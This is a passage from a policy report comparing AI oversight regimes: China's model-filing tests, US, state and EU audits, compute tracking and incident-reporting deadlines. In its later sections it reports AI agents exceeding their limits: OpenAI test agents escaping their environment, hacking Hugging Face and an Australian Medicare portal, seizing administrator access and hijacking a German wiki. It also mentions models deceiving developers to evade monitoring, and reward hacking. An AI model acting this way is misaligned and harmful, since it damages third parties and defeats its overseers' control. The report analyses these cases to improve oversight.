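3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the service and passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC carries out its own review and may demand changes. Once it accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

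A company that builds an app on another company's filed model usually goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, and CAISI reported about 40 evaluations a year later. These counts are not directly comparable, because CAISI studies a few of the most capable models in depth, while the CAC checks whether a large number of ordinary products are fit for the public. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials tested companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping.

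China's current test standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets requirements for training data, the model and the safety measures around it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, and more than half of its pages are an appendix of reference methods for assessment. So a company could formally use other methods, but it has little reason to if it needs the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept its filing.

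The standard grew out of a technical document, TC260-003, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024. That document set the following minimum figures, some of which the 2025 standard may have changed:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword search or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
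| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

Without the last row, a model could pass by refusing everything sensitive. The questions in that row cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model must be able to discuss them acceptably.

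The 2024 document sorts the dangers into 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as breaches of intellectual property, seven the rights and health of individuals, and two inaccurate or unreliable answers. The bank of 2,000 questions needs at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14:

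(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 850 + 280 = 1,130 questions

The company can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes. At least 42.5% of the question bank must concern political and social content or discrimination. None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so no questions on those subjects are required. A few questions about making explosives or poisons might still be included under terrorism or harm to health. The document urges developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers.

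The pass marks also suit content control better than catastrophic risk. A company whose model refuses 95% of forbidden requests can keep most objectionable material off its service, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer can keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. The tests are also run on the finished service with its filters in place, so they reveal little about what the underlying model could do without those filters.

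*Cybersecurity Technology* is CSET's English translation of China's 2025 standard. In their introduction, the translators say the final text has much more detail on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. They question how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

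### Compulsory content checks and voluntary catastrophe tests?

Commentators often say that China has compulsory checks aimed at content, while the United States has voluntary ones aimed at catastrophic risk. The table sets out the evidence for each part of that claim.

| Regime | Must a developer take part? | Who runs the tests | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | No | NSA and other agencies | Cyber |
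| CAISI agreements | No | CAISI | Cyber, biological, chemical |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if large | The developer | Weapons, cyber, loss of control |
| UK AISI agreements | No | UK AISI | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes; signing the Code is optional | The developer; AI Office if needed | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation |
| China's filing | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | The company, then the CAC | Content, discrimination, individual rights |

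A company cannot lawfully offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public without completing China's filing procedure, in which the questions are overwhelmingly about content. Chinese policy as a whole also addresses other risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers weapons and loss of control, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commit the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither sets a test that a model must pass.

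China has researchers who can test models for catastrophic risks, but no rule that makes the results a condition of launch. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and other dangers. For each risk, it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" at an intolerable level. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most were above the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

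In the United States, the federal arrangements are voluntary, but California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk. Federal work on catastrophic risk is limited, since the June framework covers only cyber capabilities and agencies have dealt with loss of control mainly through advice. American testers also examine political content, at least in foreign models. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives.

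The EU's duties for developers are compulsory and cover catastrophic risks, which is the clearest evidence that governments can combine the two approaches. Their weakness is that they rely on developers to do most of the testing. CAISI and UK AISI have more hands-on experience with unreleased models, but only because the companies choose to give them access.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the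 capacity and security clearances to do this instead of the government.

Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launch, which is close to the licensing that Trump's order disclaims. They could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That clause would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. The bill was still before House committees in November, and it will lapse with the others on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

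## Auditing developers and tracking computing power

A developer can change a model after its release test by training it further or connecting it to new tools. It may also use a stronger successor internally for months before anyone outside the company sees it. To monitor developers during these periods, a state can use auditors, legal powers to demand documents, or records of AI chips. Auditors and inspectors can learn how a company handles a model. Chip records are much less detailed, but they can show a large training run that the company has not disclosed.

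### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and must assess the developer's internal controls.

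The developer picks and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the developer and that the fee cannot depend on the results. The auditor still has a reason to please the developer, which could hire someone else next year.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. According to the bill's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's safety framework must also cover risks from internal use. An auditor can therefore check how a company handles a model it has never released.

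However, the audit assesses compliance, not directly whether a model is safe. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit against the law's section on safety frameworks, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied". A company that promised little in its framework could therefore pass even if one that promised a lot fails.

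The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and copies go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer that barely meets the $500 million revenue test, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more.

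Employees are the people most likely to notice what happens at a developer in the year between audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries to officers and directors.

### California's rules for auditors

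California does not require audits, but in September 2026 it enacted two laws on auditors. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The second creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only those registered may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

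The developer decides whether to hire one of these auditors, chooses which one and pays for the audit. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as it does not depend on the result. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives the auditor a right to see anything in particular, though AB 1405 requires the report to disclose any material gaps in access. The auditor gives the report to the developer and has no duty to send the state a copy, so officials may never learn of a bad finding.

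Early versions of SB 813 would have given audits more legal weight. The first would have protected the developer of a certified model from liability for injuries and property damage. A later version would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to rebut this. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This gives companies less reason to pay for an audit than the earlier versions would have, but it also keeps lenient auditors from selling legal protection.

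The legislature also weakened a rule on auditors going to work for companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. It keeps a 12-month restriction on audits by people who used to work for the company in a role related to the audit.

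### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, whose corporate signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment. It covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
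2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The first commitment includes training, so it covers unreleased models. The mention of hacking is a fairly direct response to the summer's incidents.

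The company picks the auditor and will presumably pay for the audit, because the Accord provides no public money. The Accord also does not define what the auditor may see. If the auditor finds a problem, the board committee must ensure that it is fixed but has no duty to tell the government or the public. These committees will also vary in independence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

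According to Business Standard, the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet and agree on standards among themselves. In December they accepted deadlines for having an auditor in place, but the deadlines do not specify what the auditor may demand. Although the Accord is voluntary, the Federal Trade Commission might treat a company's false public claim about its audits as deceptive. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

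### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has promised to accept closer scrutiny than the Accord requires. In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He named METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, as an example of a suitable evaluator. OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

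Such a team could see a problem develop during training, months before an annual auditor arrived. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. A bad finding also has no fixed consequence, so the company can fix the problem, argue with the evaluators or end the arrangement.

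Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors, but he goes too far in concluding that METR could not be a meaningful check. An evaluator who can watch training and has a contractually protected right to speak publicly about it might still deter a company from cutting corners.

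In its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, METR depended in another way on OpenAI, the company under investigation, which provided its tools. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Credits are not a fee, but METR needed them for its work. It also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, and such a model might overlook flaws it shares with the agents it is analysing.

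Access to documents and models is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In a post that CNBC quoted, the company wrote that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

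### Should the state assign the auditor?

In all these arrangements, the developer can choose who examines it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His testimony is strong evidence of the pressure because METR has little to gain from admitting it, but it does not show that METR has ever softened a finding.

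In November, California's expert panel proposed that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of any that lost their independence. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Auditors would have to give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These recommendations would take effect only if California's legislature turned them into law.

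An experiment in another industry supports this approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial and published the results in 2013. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

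The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. AI audits are also harder to check than chimney readings, which a second inspector can repeat fairly easily, because AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are often weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the settings of the test. A state-assigned auditor would be freer to report bad news but no better at predicting a model's behaviour.

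Having the state assign evaluators could also create political pressure. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks from AI. A hostile administration could use such complaints to exclude critics of the industry, so random assignment from a licensed pool would be safer than letting officials choose. The pool would have to grow first, because only a handful of small organisations do this work. The European Union can also draw on 60 independent experts it appointed in June 2026, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks without a contract from a developer.

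### Powers to demand information

Chinese regulators can inspect a developer without its invitation. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider must cooperate with an inspection and explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. It must also give officials the technical help and data they need. The CAC's 2023 procedural rules let its officers question people, carry out inspections and preserve evidence. If a company refuses, the authorities can order it to comply and, in serious cases, suspend its service.

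Article 19 does not cover models for internal use, which is also the main gap in the Interim Measures as a whole. Other Chinese laws partly fill this gap. The Data Security Law, for example, requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Chinese officials could probably obtain information about an internal model if they knew to ask for it, but no public rule requires the developer to tell them that the model exists. Officials who take part in inspections must keep trade secrets confidential, which protects companies but means the public learns little about what the inspections find.

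Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a narrower power to demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission sent its first binding requests in August 2026. A developer that doesn't answer, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined as much as a developer that refuses access to its model.

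A binding request is most useful when officials already suspect something specific, such as a test that a developer left out of its Model Report. It is less useful for discovering an unknown model, since officials have to know what to ask. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable power.

### What computing power reveals

Large training runs leave physical traces. Suppose that a developer wants to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

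10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 40 megawatts. The chip supplier, the data-centre owner and the electricity company could all notice a project of that size, even if the developer kept the model to itself.

The United States briefly required developers to report such runs. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to describe their plans, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in adversarial tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and power of those clusters. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy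 Development and Use* lists it as defunct.

Cloud providers could supply some of the same information by checking who their customers are and how many chips they rent. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. It had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. A developer could evade such reports by splitting its work among several providers, so that none saw the full run. Regulators would then need to combine the providers' records to notice it. Splitting the work would make training slower and more difficult, because chips in different data centres cannot exchange data as quickly as chips in the same one.

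Chip location tracking has a different purpose, which is to find out whether someone has smuggled an advanced chip into a country that American export controls are meant to keep it out of. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

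If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it must be within 800 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds over fibre. Someone could add a delay to make a chip look farther away, but could not make it look much closer. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine near the server could reply in its place.

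| Record | What it reveals | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of training runs | Who is training a large model, and when | Federal duty revoked in January 2025 | No public rule based on training compute |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents many chips, and for how long | Proposed in 2024, not final when Biden left office | Identity checks compulsory since December 2022 under an anti-fraud law |
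| Chip location tracking | Roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing | Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025 | No known requirement; CAC has raised security concerns |

These records don't show what a model can do, and they become less informative as developers get more capability from the same amount of computing power. California's panel recommended that developers also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This figure would help a state notice if a company were using thousands of chips to run AI agents as researchers without starting a reportable training run.

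Cloud customers may object that reporting exposes their business plans. A provider can limit the intrusion by reporting only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours of use, without reading the customer's data or code. A rival could still learn a lot from knowing that a company had just rented 29,000 chips. A government database of the largest clusters would also attract spies and saboteurs, which is a reason to collect few details and restrict access to them.

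China objects to location tracking as a risk to its own security. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that building in remote control would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. Supporters of tracking can answer that a chip does not need a remote off switch to report its location, and that outside experts could inspect the software. Chinese buyers would still have to trust updates from an American company, which would have to obey American law.

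## Reporting serious incidents to the state

A government has to learn of an incident before it can stop the model involved, and tests before release and yearly audits are unlikely to catch an attack in progress. California's legislature gave a similar reason for the reporting duty in SB 53, stating that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, according to the text published by AGORA.

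Reports are useful even after an attack has ended, because the model responsible may still be running. OpenAI's agents finished their intrusion into Hugging Face on 13 July 2026. Six days later, agents in the company's tests were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. An order on 13 July to suspend the tests might have prevented that, but no official knew of a reason to issue one.

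### What companies must report, and when

| Rule and status | What is reportable | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery |
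| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition as California | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule as California | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| California expert panel (recommendation) | A wider range of incidents | Developers to government agencies | 48 hours instead of 15 days | Discovery, if SB 53's wording stays |
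| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | "Covered incident" | Covered entity to the Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under a binding duty in the AI Act) | "Serious incident" | Signatory to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures (in force since 1 November 2025) | Network incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Network operator, usually to the provincial office of the CAC | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Discovering or learning of the incident |

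All these deadlines are counted from when the company learns of the incident, not from when it happens. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company could claim that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes that claim harder, because its 72-hour period also starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under the EU Code, a company that knows about an attack but has no idea that its own model was involved does not yet have a deadline.

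California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of these:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
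- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last item does not apply if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The first item would not require a developer to report even the theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign intelligence service, as long as nobody was hurt.

In Europe, the same theft could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. The Code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An attack on a network can spread while officials wait, which may be why a breach has a shorter deadline than a death. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final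 report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers that have not signed must still report "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' print of the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They would also have to report interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control, even if no one is harmed. California's law leaves out some of these warning signs. But the House bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

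China's four-hour deadline is by far the shortest for an ordinary company, though it comes from general cybersecurity rules that apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one. An incident counts as "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts and add the rest later.

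China's AI-specific rules are less exact. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a generative AI provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but sets no deadline in hours. It also requires a provider to report when it finds someone using the service for illegal activities. A national standards committee has published advisory guidance on emergency response for generative AI services. None of these documents sets a deadline specifically for reporting an AI agent that escapes its developer's control.

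### The Hugging Face and Medicare timelines

In July, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking skills when agents left the test environment. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

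Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their test environment, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found the connection. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The other case took far longer to emerge. On 18 June, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. The company said the agent had not accessed personal health records.

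The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied to each incident. OpenAI has disclosed only the month in which it discovered the Medicare breach, so the last column runs from 1 to 31 August. The table leaves out the 24-hour rule for imminent danger because neither incident is known to have put lives at risk.

| Deadline | Hugging Face, from first intrusion (11 July) | Hugging Face, from discovery (20 July) | Medicare, from access (18 June) | Medicare, from discovery (August) |
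|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (SB 53, AI Kill Switch Act) | 26 July | 4 August | 3 July | 16 August to 15 September |
| 5 days (EU Code, cyber breach) | 16 July | 25 July | 23 June | 6 August to 5 September |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 14 July | 23 July | 21 June | 4 August to 3 September |
| 48 hours (California panel) | 13 July | 22 July | 20 June | 3 August to 2 September |
| 4 hours (China) | 11 July | 20 July | 18 June | 1 to 31 August |

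In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published a statement on 21 July, before every deadline counted from discovery except China's. The statement was public rather than a report to a regulator, but the company could also have filed a report by then. If the deadlines had been counted from the first intrusion, OpenAI could have met only the 15-day one, because it did not know about its own role for nine days.

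In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the access. It would have missed every deadline shorter than 15 days, no matter which day in August it learned of the breach. It would have met the 15-day deadline only if it learned on or after 26 August. A 15-day rule could therefore have allowed much of the delay that angered Australia's government.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Wanting to be accurate is reasonable, but it does not justify a long deadline, because California and New York both let a developer amend its report when it learns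 more.

A 48-hour deadline also looks workable. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This example weakens any claim that a large developer needs 15 days to send a first warning, though it does not prove that every company could send one within 48 hours.

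### Would the companies have had to report at all?

These deadlines apply only if an incident is reportable, and neither case clearly is under the American definitions. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The only clause that might still apply is the one in the two state laws about deceiving the developer.

California could reasonably argue that the Hugging Face incident fell under this clause. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls and gave themselves administrator access. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether models would deceive the company, so the exemption for evaluations would not obviously apply. OpenAI could reply that its agents were trying to finish their tasks and did not try to deceive anyone, or that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of mass casualties. SB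 53 was in force in July, but it exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed one.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, whether OpenAI would have to report the incident could depend on what counts as "testing". The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as taking place "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. But it also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI calls the whole episode an evaluation. What counts as testing would also affect whether officials could order a shutdown.

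A company might avoid the duty to report the Medicare breach by calling the activity an evaluation rather than training, even though the Medicare portal was equally exposed either way. The Straits Times reported that the breach happened during an evaluation, whereas CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that it happened during training. The bill's exemption for structured testing could cover an evaluation, but ordinary training is harder to describe that way.

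Some exemption for testing makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a company that had to report every success might test less. Lawmakers could keep the exemption but end it as soon as a model accesses a system outside the test without permission. A company would then have to report an agent that entered a real government website during a test, but not one that deceived a simulated administrator.

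The EU's definition fits both cases better, because a cyberattack can be a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Like the AI Act's other duties, it is weaker on unreleased models. In the Hugging Face case, the AI Office could cite GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement. The Medicare breach would be harder, because the model known to be responsible was a prototype.

China's reporting measures apply mainly to the operator of the affected network, here Hugging Face and Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal. An operator can report an intrusion before anyone knows who the attacker is. If Hugging Face had been under such a duty and the incident had been serious enough to trigger it, officials would have known about the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, four days before OpenAI found its connection to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI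 server, which might have helped officials make the connection sooner.

The same approach would have failed in Australia. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Because a victim may not notice an intrusion and a developer may not trace it to its model, a state needs reports from both, and someone to compare them.

### Late detection

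OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline and added new protections. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

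Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says that incident responders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

If a law had required a report within 72 hours of the discovery on 5 July, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. Officials could at least have asked why the tests had resumed. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. None of the American definitions clearly covers such a near miss, although the California panel's call for wider reporting could lead to one that does.

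A duty to report near misses could produce too many reports to be useful if it covered "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI describes this as a common problem in training. It would be more practical to require a report when a model gains administrator access that nobody gave it, or reaches the internet despite controls meant to prevent this.

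Counting the reporting deadline from discovery also rewards poor monitoring, because a company can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Counting from the incident itself would be unfair to a company that could not reasonably have known about it. A better rule would require developers to monitor their agents and keep logs, and would count from when a reasonably careful company would have recognised the incident. New York's reasonable-belief test is closer to this, but it still depends on facts the developer has actually learned.

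Searching for old incidents is expensive. Information Age reported that, at the time of the Sydney hearing, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. At that rate, two days of review cost more than the maximum penalty under SB 53, which is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

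The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. If it had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 1 August, the report would have been 25 days late and the maximum penalty would have been $50 million. OpenAI might have argued that the late report was a minor violation, which the bill excuses if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

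Outside investigators can also miss the earliest warnings if the company limits what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together, rather than on why staff let the June evaluation continue or when OpenAI should have told the authorities. A state investigator with its own power to demand records could choose which dates to examine.

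### Victims in other countries

Other countries besides Australia were affected. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents acted against its intentions.

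OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, CNA reported. American state law would not have helped Australia much. SB 53 directs ordinary reports to California's emergency office and does not require the developer to tell the victim. The office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's officials may, but need not, share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's.

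The AI Kill Switch Act would have companies report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, and would exempt non-public information in those reports from disclosure laws. It would not require a company to contact foreign victims. Governments could alert each other instead, but that would be slower than a direct warning from the developer, which usually knows which systems its agents reached.

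On 10 November Australia's government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. It plans to require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to create a regulator that can impose penalties. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. Companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties, but the government has not said what the deadline will be, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

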